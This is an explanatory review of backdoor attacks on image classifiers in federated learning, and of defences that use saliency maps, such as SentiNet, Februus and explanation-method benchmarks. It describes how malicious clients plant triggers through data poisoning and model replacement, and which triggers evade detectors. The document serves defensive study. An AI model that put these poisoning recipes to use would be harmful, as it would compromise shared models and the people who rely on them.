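# Using explanation methods to detect backdoor attacks in federated learning

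## Federated learning, backdoors and saliency maps

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients, without any of them handing the data over. Clients may be phones, banks or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them into a global model. This protects privacy, but because only the client sees what it trains on, a malicious client can teach its copy a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input.

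Explanation methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, or heat map, that can be overlaid on the picture. Suppose a road-sign classifier outputs "speed limit" for a stop sign with a sticker on it. If the heat map is bright on the sticker and dark on the lettering, the sticker may well be a trigger. Researchers have used this idea to build detectors for suspicious inputs and for suspicious clients.

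### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, comes from a group at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had phones in mind, where the useful training data include private photos and everything a person types, passwords among them. A neural network is in the end a long list of numbers, its weights, and training means adjusting them. Write $w_t$ for the weights of the global model at the start of round $t$. The round then has four steps:

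1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches. For every batch $b$ it moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error on that batch, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the error and $\eta$ the step size. It may go through its data once or several times.
3. Client $k$ uploads its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ or, what amounts to the same thing, the difference between them and $w_t$. The data stay where they are.
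4. The server averages the uploads, counting each client in proportion to its data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total over the clients in the average. Suppose three clients have 600, 300 and 100 examples and return values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for one weight. The new global value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.37. Without the third client it would have been 0.30, so a client with a tenth of the data and a very different value moves the result only slightly.

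Averaging the weights of two networks does not generally give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate samples of 600 images each. The average performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either classifier. The broadcast in the first step provides this common start. Federated averaging reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, after 2,000 rounds. Ordinary training needed 99,000 updates to reach the same accuracy, and in a federated setting each update would have required a round of communication.

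Clients' data usually differ. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and some people take far more pictures than others. If the training examples were dealt to clients at random, each client's average error would, in expectation, equal the error over the whole dataset. Such data are called independent and identically distributed, or IID. Otherwise, the data are non-IID. McMahan and colleagues created an extreme case by sorting a set of handwritten digits by label and giving each of 100 clients two slices, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. In one configuration, the model took 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 rounds when the data were dealt at random.

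Most later experiments use a tunable version of the same method. They draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over proportions, whose parameter α sets how even the mix is. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies α values up to 0.1 as extremely non-IID, values from about 0.3 to 1 as moderately non-IID, and values of 100 or more as practically IID. α is worth checking in any study of malicious clients because it controls how much the honest clients differ from one another.

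### How a client plants a backdoor

The basic method for planting a backdoor predates its use in federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added a trigger to copies of some training images, gave those copies the labels they wanted, and trained the network on the clean and altered images together. Ordinary training plants the backdoor without any change to the network's design, because the easiest way for the network to fit the altered images is to learn that the trigger overrides everything else in the image.

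Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner. One version of the attack trained the network to label every triggered digit as the next digit up. The resulting network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits as intended. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network. The attack worked even when triggered images made up a tenth of the training set.

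These figures show that a test on clean images does not reveal a backdoor, because the backdoored model behaves like an honest one when the trigger is absent. Someone who does not know the trigger has no triggered images to test with. Gu and colleagues got a similar result with photographs of American road signs. A network with a backdoor for a yellow square scored 89.3% on clean signs, against 90.0% for the honest network, and labelled about 90% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

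They also examined the road-sign network's last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that retains information about where things are in the image. Three groups of neurons there became active only when the trigger was present. This is encouraging for defenders because some of the most common explanation methods compute their maps from this layer.

In federated learning, the attacker doesn't need access to the server or to anyone else's data. It takes over or enrols a client and follows the recipe in the second step of the round. *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next. The malicious client uploads its poisoned update, the server averages it with the others, and the global model sent back to every client contains the backdoor.

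Averaging offers some protection. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) found that when a client merely trains on triggered images and submits the result, the other clients' updates cancel most of its contribution and the global model soon forgets the backdoor. An attacker can instead submit poisoned updates round after round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) says this embeds the backdoor gradually, though the effect may fade if only one client is attacking. The attacker can also enlarge its update so that it outweighs the others, a technique known as model replacement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one enlarged update in one round can be enough, with no loss of accuracy on the model's ordinary task. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks* considers model replacement less realistic in practice,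 but *RAB$^2$-DEF* (2024) says it often accompanies backdoor attacks, so defences should still account for it.

The server has difficulty detecting these attacks because it cannot inspect the training data. It also cannot simply reject unusual updates, since federated learning is meant to learn from unusual data, and honest clients with non-IID data routinely send such updates. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol under which the server sees only the combined update and never an individual client's contribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this protects attackers as well as honest clients.

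Some triggers, such as a sticker or a block of pixels, cover one small area of an image. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) also describes attacks that blend a faint pattern into the whole image or warp it slightly, so that a person sees nothing wrong. A trigger can also be a feature that the image already contains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained models to label cars with racing stripes as birds, so an innocent user's unaltered photograph can set off the backdoor.

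### Attack success rate, and two attacks without a trigger

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, make the definition precise. Take test images from every class except the attacker's target class $t$, add the trigger to all of them, and compute

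$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of triggered images that the model labels } t}{\text{number of triggered images}}$$

The attack success rate leaves out images from class $t$ because a model with no backdoor should label them $t$ anyway. In a test set of 1,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, 100 belong to $t$, so counting them would give a perfectly accurate model a success rate of 10%. Excluding them leaves 900 triggered images, and if a model labels 855 of these $t$, the attack success rate is 95%. This rate should always be reported with the accuracy on clean images, because an attack that greatly reduces that accuracy is easy to spot.

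The only aim of untargeted poisoning is to degrade the global model's performance. Malicious clients send manipulated updates that lower its overall accuracy or keep training from converging. These attacks use no trigger, and much of the literature calls them Byzantine attacks. They can do great damage, but an ordinary accuracy test can detect it.

Label flipping lies somewhere in between. The client changes the labels of one class to another, for example from aeroplane to bird, but leaves the images unaltered. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) stresses that the attacker does not need to know the network's design, its error function or the overall distribution of the data. The study measures the harm by class recall, the share of a class's true members that the model labels correctly. A flipped class loses recall on ordinary images. These images contain no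 trigger, so a heat map of one cannot reveal a foreign patch, and any evidence of the attack has to come from the client's model.

### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) devised Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier. These networks pass an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter slides across its input and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones respond to parts of objects. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the maps represent parts of objects and still show where those parts are in the image.

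Call the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ $A_{ij}^k$, and let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$ before it turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k$ measures how much the score would rise if that one value rose slightly. Grad-CAM first averages these gradients over all $Z$ positions in the map, which gives a single weight for the whole map:

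$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

A large positive weight means that more of this pattern would raise the score for $c$, and a negative weight means that more of it would lower the score. Multiplying a map by its weight then estimates what the pattern contributed at each position, on the simplifying assumption that the rest of the network acts like a straight line. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part, an operation called ReLU that replaces every negative number with zero:

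$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

The straight-line assumption holds exactly for networks that compute the class score directly as a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages. In these networks, the values in Grad-CAM's weighted sum of the feature maps add up to the score, apart from a constant factor. Grad-CAM generalises an older method, CAM, which was made for networks of this kind.

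A small example has two maps, each with two rows and two columns. Map A has the value 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Its gradients are 0.8 at the top left and 0.4 elsewhere, so its weight is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.5. Map B has the value 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Its gradient is −0.25 everywhere, so its weight is −0.25.

| Position | 0.5 × map A | −0.25 × map B | Sum | Positive part |
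|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The heat map is 2 at the top left and 0 everywhere else. Map B's response at the bottom right counted against the class, so the last step removes it. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the removal by noting that negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture, and that the maps localised objects less well without this step.

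A saliency map depends on the class for which it is computed. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights the cat rather than the dog. A defender looking for a trigger therefore computes the map for the label that the model predicted, which is the attacker's label if the backdoor has been activated.

Grad-CAM has weaknesses that matter for small triggers. Its map is only as fine as the feature maps, which were 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and stretching it to the size of the image makes it smoother but no more precise. The map can also mislead because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map. *MetaCAM* (2023) points out that a position with a negative gradient can therefore get a positive weight, if the average for its feature map is positive.

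### Four other explanation methods

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM*, a variant that produces usable maps from earlier, finer layers as well as from the last one. As *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) explains, it weights each position by its own gradient instead of the average, with negative gradients set to zero. The top left cell in the example above would get 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

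LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, using each patch's coefficient as its score.

SHAP uses a scoring method from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's score as the change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its average output. The exact calculation takes so long that practical versions such as Kernel SHAP estimate the scores from samples.

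*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, usually a black image, to the real image and accumulates each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies the accumulated gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline to get a score. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and the baseline.

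The methods differ a good deal in what they require.

| Method | Access to the model | Work for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
| LayerCAM | The same, at one or more layers | Similar to Grad-CAM for each layer |
| LIME | Outputs only | Many altered copies; about ten minutes for a large image network in 2016 |
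| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only, plus values to stand in for missing features | One or more model calls for each sampled combination of features |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at the input pixels | 20 to 300 model calls |

Each method also has blind spots that result from its design, which an attacker could exploit. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a black patch a score of zero, however much the patch affects the prediction, because the patch matches the baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME could not explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the tone covers the whole photograph rather than a single patch. LIME would have the same difficulty with a faint trigger spread over the whole image.

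More generally, Sundararajan and colleagues observed that when a heat map highlights something absurd, it is hard to tell whether the error is in the model or the explanation method. A backdoor is one of the few cases where the experimenter knows in advance what the map should highlight, because they planted the trigger.

### Checking an input and checking a client

A defender can use a saliency map to check whether a particular prediction rests on a trigger. The defender computes the map for the label that the global model has given an image, then looks for a region that drives the decision but is not part of the object. SentiNet, an early detector of this type, was built for single models outside federated learning. The check requires the image and access to the model's internals for Grad-CAM, or only its outputs for LIME. An automated detector will usually also need some clean images to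 establish what a normal map looks like. Because the check does not need anyone's update or training data, a client can run it as easily as the server can, and it works with secure aggregation. However, the trigger has to be in the image, so the check cannot detect a backdoor until someone uses it. Finding a trigger also does not show which client planted the backdoor.

To find that client, the server can run the same image, called a probe image, through every client's uploaded model and compare the heat maps. If nine maps are bright on the car and the tenth is bright on an empty corner, the tenth client deserves a closer look. The server needs each client's update separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. It also needs at least one suitable image of its own and enough honest clients to show what is normal, but it does not need the clients' data.

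Comparing saliency maps across clients can flag honest clients and miss backdoored ones. Honest clients with non-IID data may produce different maps simply because their data differ, and a server that removes them loses the unusual data it wanted. A backdoored model is trained to behave normally when the trigger is absent, so its map for a clean probe image may look normal. Every client also starts each round from the same global model, so once a backdoor is in that model, honest clients start with it too. Until their own training removes it, even a probe image that contains the trigger may produce much the same map from every client.

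## Experiments on single models: locating a trigger in an image

Researchers first used saliency maps to find triggers in models that one party had trained in one place. They were concerned with a company that downloads a classifier, or pays someone to train one, and cannot tell whether it contains a backdoor. Anyone who uses a federated model after training has much the same problem.

A heat map alone cannot show that an image contains a trigger, because every heat map has a brightest region, and in a clean photograph that region usually lies on the object. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) distinguishes triggers from objects automatically by cutting out the bright region, pasting it onto other pictures and counting how often the classifier gives them the original image's label. This test works because the triggers it targets are effective on almost any image, whereas a dog's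 ear pasted onto a picture of a lorry does not normally make a classifier output "dog".

### SentiNet step by step

SentiNet needs a set of clean images (the experiments used 100) but no example of a trigger. Suppose the model has labeled a suspicious image $y$.

1. SentiNet proposes other classes that the image might contain. An algorithm called selective search divides the image into segments along its edges and patterns, and the model classifies each segment separately. SentiNet keeps the two most confident labels other than $y$.
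2. It computes a Grad-CAM heat map for $y$ and one for each proposed class. It turns each map into a mask by keeping the positions whose value is above 15% of the map's maximum.
3. It isolates the suspect region by subtracting the masks of the proposed classes from the mask for $y$. In one face-recognition example, the map for the attacker's label covered both the trigger and the real face, and the subtraction left only the trigger.
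4. It pastes the region onto every clean image and counts how many of them the model now labels $y$.
5. It fills the same region with a meaningless pattern, normally random noise, pastes that onto the clean images and records the model's average confidence in its answers.
6. It decides from the two scores whether the image is an attack.

Write $R$ for the region, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the clean images and $f$ for the model. The two scores are then

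$$\text{fooled} = \#\{\, i : f(x_i \text{ with } R) = y \,\}$$

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{conf}(x_i \text{ with noise in place of } R)$$

The second score is necessary because a large region can change the label by covering up other objects. If a dog's head fills half of a photograph, pasting it onto a picture of a lorry hides most of the lorry and leaves a dog in view, so the model will correctly label the picture "dog". Pasting noise of the same shape instead shows how much of this effect comes from the covering alone. If the model remains confident, the region is not hiding much, and its content must have changed the labels. If its confidence drops sharply, the region was hiding the objects underneath.

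In an invented example, a backdoored classifier labels a cat "bird" because of a small sticker in the corner of the picture. The classifier correctly labels a close-up of a dog and a street scene with a bicycle in the distance.

| Region cut out | Share of the image | Clean images that take its label, of 100 | Average confidence with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker (trigger) | 4% | 93 | 0.94 |
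| Dog's head | 45% | 68 | 0.41 |
| Distant bicycle | 5% | 4 | 0.93 |

A rule that flagged any region with a count above 50 would catch the sticker but also wrongly flag the dog. The sticker is the only region where both scores are high, and it changes nearly every label even though it covers almost none of the image.

SentiNet derives its cut-off from clean images alone rather than fixing it in advance, which is useful to a defender who has never seen the trigger. It puts a sample of clean images through the same procedure and plots each one as a point, with one score on each axis. It then fits a curve along the outer edge of these points and measures the average distance from the curve to the few clean points beyond it. A new image that lies beyond the curve by more than this distance counts as an attack.

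### SentiNet's results

Chou and colleagues tested three networks that other researchers had published, two of which contained backdoors. The first was a face-recognition network whose weights an attacker had altered after training, so that a small square in the bottom right corner of an image made it output one particular person's name. The second was a road-sign network from Gu and colleagues (*BadNets*), with a yellow flower as its trigger. The third, a classifier of everyday photographs, had no backdoor. The attack on it was an adversarial patch, a pattern optimised to fool a model nobody has tampered with, which made the classifier output "toaster".

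| Network | Attack | Attacks caught (true positives) | Clean images flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Backdoor, square trigger | 365 of 368 (99.2%) | 1 of 400 (0.3%) |
| Road signs | Backdoor, yellow flower | 114 of 134 (85%) | 19 of 145 (13.1%) |
| Everyday photographs | Adversarial patch, no backdoor | 333 of 338 (98.5%) | 4.8% |

The true positive rates count only images that had fooled the network. Chou and colleagues report a mean true positive rate of 96.22% over five tests. Two used the face network with different noise patterns, and two used adversarial patches on the uncompromised network, so the average gives little weight to the road signs, where SentiNet did worst.

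A false positive rate of 13.1% would make SentiNet hard to use in practice. If one sign in a thousand carried the trigger, SentiNet would raise about 150 false alarms for every trigger it caught. At its rates on the face network, it would raise two or three.

Chou and colleagues blame the coarseness of the heat map for the poor result on road signs. Grad-CAM computed the map from a layer with a grid of 12 by 12 cells in the road-sign network and 16 by 16 in the face network. With larger cells, the mask includes more of the sign around the flower, so the pasted region contains features of both. The explanation is plausible, but the two networks also differ in design, task and trigger, and no experiment changed the grid alone.

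They also filmed a banana with and without a printed adversarial patch beside it. SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7% of the 541 frames that contained it and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the 610 frames that did not. Averaging over several frames would remove most of these errors, but this can't be done with a single photograph.

Large patches were harder to detect. A partly transparent patch covering more than about 35% of the image could fall below the decision boundary and still fool the network 90% of the time. The second score causes this weakness, because a large patch hides the objects beneath it just as the dog's head does.

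Chou and colleagues put the running time at about 2.5 seconds per image, with about 2 seconds for selective search, 0.4 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for classifying the pasted images. The last figure is an estimate for efficient software. Their own software took about 2.5 seconds for that step, so the prototype must have needed nearly 5 seconds in total. They consider a total of 2.5 seconds acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for a self-driving car.

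### Februus: removing the region and repainting it

A car approaching a junction also cannot reject a suspicious image of a stop sign, because it needs a classification to act on. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore drops the paste test and aims to make every image safe to classify, whether or not it contains a trigger.

Februus computes the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and replaces the region above a threshold with a box of neutral colour. A second network then fills the box with what was probably there, and the original classifier labels the repaired picture. Leaving the box unfilled can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%.

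Februus fills the holes with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces the missing parts of the image and two other networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish the repaired images from real ones. One discriminator evaluates the whole image and the other only the repaired patch. The networks train on ordinary images with grey shapes placed over them at random, so this stage needs no labels and no knowledge of the trigger.

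The defender sets the threshold once for each task, which requires some labelled clean images. Doan and colleagues chose the threshold that removed the largest region while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out images below 2%. This was 0.7 for small colour photographs and for faces, 0.8 for German road signs and 0.5 for Belgian ones.

Poisoning 10% of the training images planted backdoors in four networks. The triggers were a flower, a Post-it note and, in the face images, realistic items such as a tattoo or a flag on a T-shirt.

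| Task | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on clean images, before and after | Accuracy on triggered images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100% → 0.25% | 90.79% → 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German road signs (GTSRB) | 100% → 0.00% | 96.78% → 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian road signs (BTSR) | 100% → 0.12% | 97.04% → 95.60% | 96.98% |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 100% → 0.00% | 91.86% → 91.79% | 91.78% |

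Repairing the images almost eliminated the backdoors. It lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, as the rule for choosing the threshold was meant to ensure. On both sets of road signs, the classifier was slightly more accurate on repaired images that had contained a trigger than on repaired clean ones. This is probably because the brightest region of a triggered image is the trigger, which the classifier doesn't need, whereas in a clean image it is part of the sign.

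Februus worked less well on larger triggers. On the German road signs, accuracy began to fall once the Post-it note covered more than 14% of the image. At 25%, attack success was still only 1.93%, but accuracy had fallen to 80.61% because Februus had to repaint too much of the image. Februus handled a trigger in several pieces well, with attack success at 0.32% after repair. The hardest case was a backdoor that worked only on the faces of 50 chosen people out of 170. Februus reduced its success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, and accuracy on the triggered images was 83.61%.

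The whole process takes 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. Doan and colleagues call this about 800 times faster than SentiNet, which they say takes 23.3 seconds. Based on the 2.5 seconds reported in SentiNet's own paper, Februus would be about 80 times faster in its slowest case, though the two groups used different hardware.

Februus is fast partly because, unlike SentiNet, it does not check whether an image is an attack. It processes every image the same way, so its operator gets correct labels without learning that anyone attempted an attack.

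### Reading the map from an earlier layer

Both systems take their maps from the end of the network, where the grid is coarse. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 14-by-14 map covers 256 pixels. A trigger of 3 by 3 pixels fills less than 4% of such a cell, and the map cannot show where in the cell it lies. Earlier layers usually have finer grids, but they respond to edges and textures that occur all over the image, so a sharper map may also be more cluttered.

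In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) compared two layers of a network on chest X-rays. They used a public collection of 112,120 images labelled for 14 diseases and added a trigger of a few black pixels to 40% of the training images. Even a single black pixel gave an attack success rate close to 100%. With a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, the network read clean X-rays as well as one trained without the trigger, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

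They then computed Grad-CAM maps at the final convolutional layer and at a middle one, the 207th of 287 by their count. For a clean X-ray, the final-layer map was bright over the middle of the lungs. When they added the trigger, the bright area moved towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. The middle-layer map showed the trigger's location more precisely, though it also had some stray bright spots on the clean image. The difference was clearest early in training.

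Nwadike and colleagues show only one example X-ray and do not measure how closely either map matched the trigger. Their comparison also does not test the resolution trade-off, because the feature maps of the middle layer they chose had the same dimensions as those of the final layer. They attribute the improvement to the kind of feature the middle layer detects. A few black pixels are a simple pattern, which earlier layers may detect better than layers that respond to whole organs. If so, the best layer depends on what the trigger looks like, which a defender does not know in advance.

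### What the detectors assume

SentiNet and Februus both assume that the trigger is compact. A trigger spread over the whole image makes most of the heat map bright, and Februus would then have to repaint nearly the whole image from the few pixels left. *HaS-Nets* (2020) calls Februus impractical against such triggers for this reason. Chou and colleagues limit SentiNet to attacks confined to one small, continuous area.

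The trigger must also dominate the prediction. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes this as the assumption that a backdoored model always "focuses" on the backdoor feature. The assumption is reasonable because a trigger overrides the rest of the image, and newer detectors still rely on it. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports that a model gives almost no attention to the ordinary content of triggered images, whether the trigger is a patch or a pattern blended into the picture, so a trigger can dominate a prediction without being compact. As its detector covers more and more of the image, the model's internal representation hardly changes until about half of the trigger is gone, and then it shifts sharply.

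Grad-CAM can fail to find a trigger even when the trigger dominates the model's prediction. SentiNet failed against the optimised triggers in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) because its heat maps did not locate them.

Finally, the defender needs a triggered input to locate the trigger. The experiments included many, and in SentiNet's tests half of the images had a trigger or patch. In deployment, an attacker might show the trigger only once, so the defender would have to check every incoming image. Running time and false alarms therefore matter as much as the detection rate.

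SentiNet's paste test also requires the trigger to work on other images. A backdoor that responds only to certain people's faces would change few labels when SentiNet pasted the trigger onto a varied set of pictures. Februus does not have this requirement because it never moves the trigger to another image.

### Later evaluations

Other researchers have confirmed that SentiNet detects simple patches. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) rebuilt it for CIFAR-10 and separated triggered from clean images with at least 97% accuracy. When the attacker had also trained the model to produce misleading explanations, accuracy was at most 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection was easier in this version than in the original because the final classifier was trained on triggered images as well as clean ones.

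The same experiment shows that the paste test can work with an imprecise mask. The overlap between mask and trigger was 0.65 at a mask threshold of 15% and only 0.37 at 55%, but accuracy was 99.3% in both cases. Pasting part of a trigger into another image is apparently enough to make the model give that image the same label.

Februus performed worse when *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on different networks and triggers. The test used the inpainting models that Doan and colleagues had released but replaced Grad-CAM with two newer variants. On German road signs, attack success after repair was 38.0% with XGradCAM and 14.6% with Grad-CAM++, whereas Doan and colleagues had reported 0%. The tests of the two variants were otherwise identical, so switching from XGradCAM to Grad-CAM++ was enough to cut the number of successful attacks by more than half.

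The damage to clean faces was more serious. Accuracy on clean VGGFace2 images fell from 95.5% to about 65%, while accuracy on triggered images after repair was about 89%. The road signs showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale, probably for the same reason. When a face has no trigger to remove, Februus removes the part that identifies the person. Doan and colleagues had lost less than 0.1 percentage points on the same dataset, so their good result seems to depend on matching the threshold and explanation method to the network.

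Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Most tests used simple visible patches, and few papers reported running time. They also ran 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments, and many that worked on small images failed on large, varied photographs. SentiNet and Februus were not among the 16. Both papers cover running time and attackers who know about the defence better than most, but they also rely on visible patches.

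Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, reach a similar judgement about defences that inspect inputs as they arrive. These defences are attractive because they do not change the model, but they add delay and false alarms, and triggers that vary with the input can evade them. The survey recommends combining several layers of defence.

Some newer systems still find and repaint a region, but without a heat map. TRIM, presented in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), divides the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model, repaints one region at a time and runs the classifier again after each change. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then repaints all the marked regions together. TRIM needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works when the defender can reach the model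 only through an online service. In its best results, it reduced attack success to 1.16% and kept accuracy on clean images at 87.87%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that a changed label does not prove there was a trigger, because repainting the real object changes the label too. TRIM therefore skips large regions, which probably contain the main object or the background. SentiNet's paste test deals with this problem more directly by checking whether pasting a region into unrelated pictures gives them the same label. A small ordinary object rarely has this effect, even when the label of the original picture depends on it, as it might on a dog's head.

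TRIM can also miss a trigger when an image contains two. If the stronger one alone can produce the attacker's label, repainting the weaker one doesn't change the label, so TRIM leaves it in place.

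## Benchmarks with known triggers: which explanation methods find them

When a detector such as Februus fails, the cause may be the heat map, the threshold or the repainting. Benchmarks with planted triggers test the heat map alone by measuring how closely its bright region matches the trigger's known position. With ordinary photographs, researchers don't know in advance which region the model relies on, so they have often asked people to judge whether a heat map looks sensible.

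Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, built an early benchmark with known triggers. In one example, a backdoored network labels any picture with a yellow square in the corner "tench", a kind of fish. Adding the square to a photograph of a harvester produces the wrong label, but the explanation method's heat map is brightest on the hay rather than the square.

### Measuring overlap and recovery

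Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 copies of three standard image networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet), which sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Half of the copies had a single target label, and their trigger was a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, placed either in the bottom right corner or at random. The other 18 had eight target labels each, and the texture, colour or shape of the trigger determined which label the network gave. The test used 100 photographs and had five steps:

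1. Add the trigger to each photograph and keep those that the network then mislabels.
2. Compute a heat map for each of these images with the explanation method under test.
3. Run an edge-detection algorithm on the heat map and draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the edges.
4. Measure how well this rectangle overlaps the trigger.
5. Restore the original photograph's pixels inside the rectangle and check whether the network now gives the correct label.

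The fourth step uses intersection over union, or IoU. If $T$ is the rectangle around the true trigger and $D$ is the detected rectangle, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } T \cap D}{\text{area of } T \cup D}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the detected rectangle matches the trigger exactly and 0 if the two do not overlap. Suppose the trigger measures 20 by 20 pixels and the detected rectangle is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the left. They overlap in 200 pixels and together cover 400 + 400 − 200 = 600, so the IoU is 200/600, or about 0.33.

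A rectangle that is too large can have the same IoU as one that is too small. For a 400-pixel trigger, a 40-by-40-pixel rectangle that contains the whole trigger scores 400/1,600 = 0.25, and so does a 10-by-10-pixel rectangle inside the trigger (100/400). Restoring the pixels in the large rectangle removes the trigger, but restoring those in the small one leaves three quarters of it in place. The fifth step distinguishes the two cases by measuring the recovery rate, the share of images that get their correct label back.

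Grad-CAM had nearly the same IoU on a ResNet-50 model (0.16) and a VGG-16 model (0.17), but the recovery rate was 100% on the first and 13% on the second. Lin and colleagues explain that the rectangle covered the entire trigger on ResNet-50 but only a small area inside the trigger on VGG-16.

### How size, position and the number of labels affected the ranking

The benchmark tested five methods besides Grad-CAM and LIME. Backpropagation scores each pixel by the gradient of the class score at that pixel. Guided backpropagation does the same but drops negative gradients as it moves back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. Occlusion slides a window over the image, hides what is under it and records how much the output changes. Feature ablation divides the image into a fixed grid of pixel groups and alters one group at a time.

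The table averages the published scores for the 18 models with one target label.

| Method | Mean IoU | Recovery, 20-pixel trigger | Recovery, 40-pixel trigger | Recovery, 60-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.43 | 94% | 84% | 67% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 82% | 45% | 48% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 80% | 71% | 68% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 80% | 72% | 61% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 76% | 75% | 70% |
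| Backpropagation | 0.46 | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 67% | 64% | 47% |

LIME was clearly best at removing small triggers, but its advantage disappeared as triggers grew, and plain backpropagation had the highest average for the largest ones. No method had the best IoU on every network. Grad-CAM, which SentiNet and Februus use, had the lowest IoU on average, although its recovery rate on ResNet-50 was about 88%. Its performance on one network is therefore weak evidence of its performance on another.

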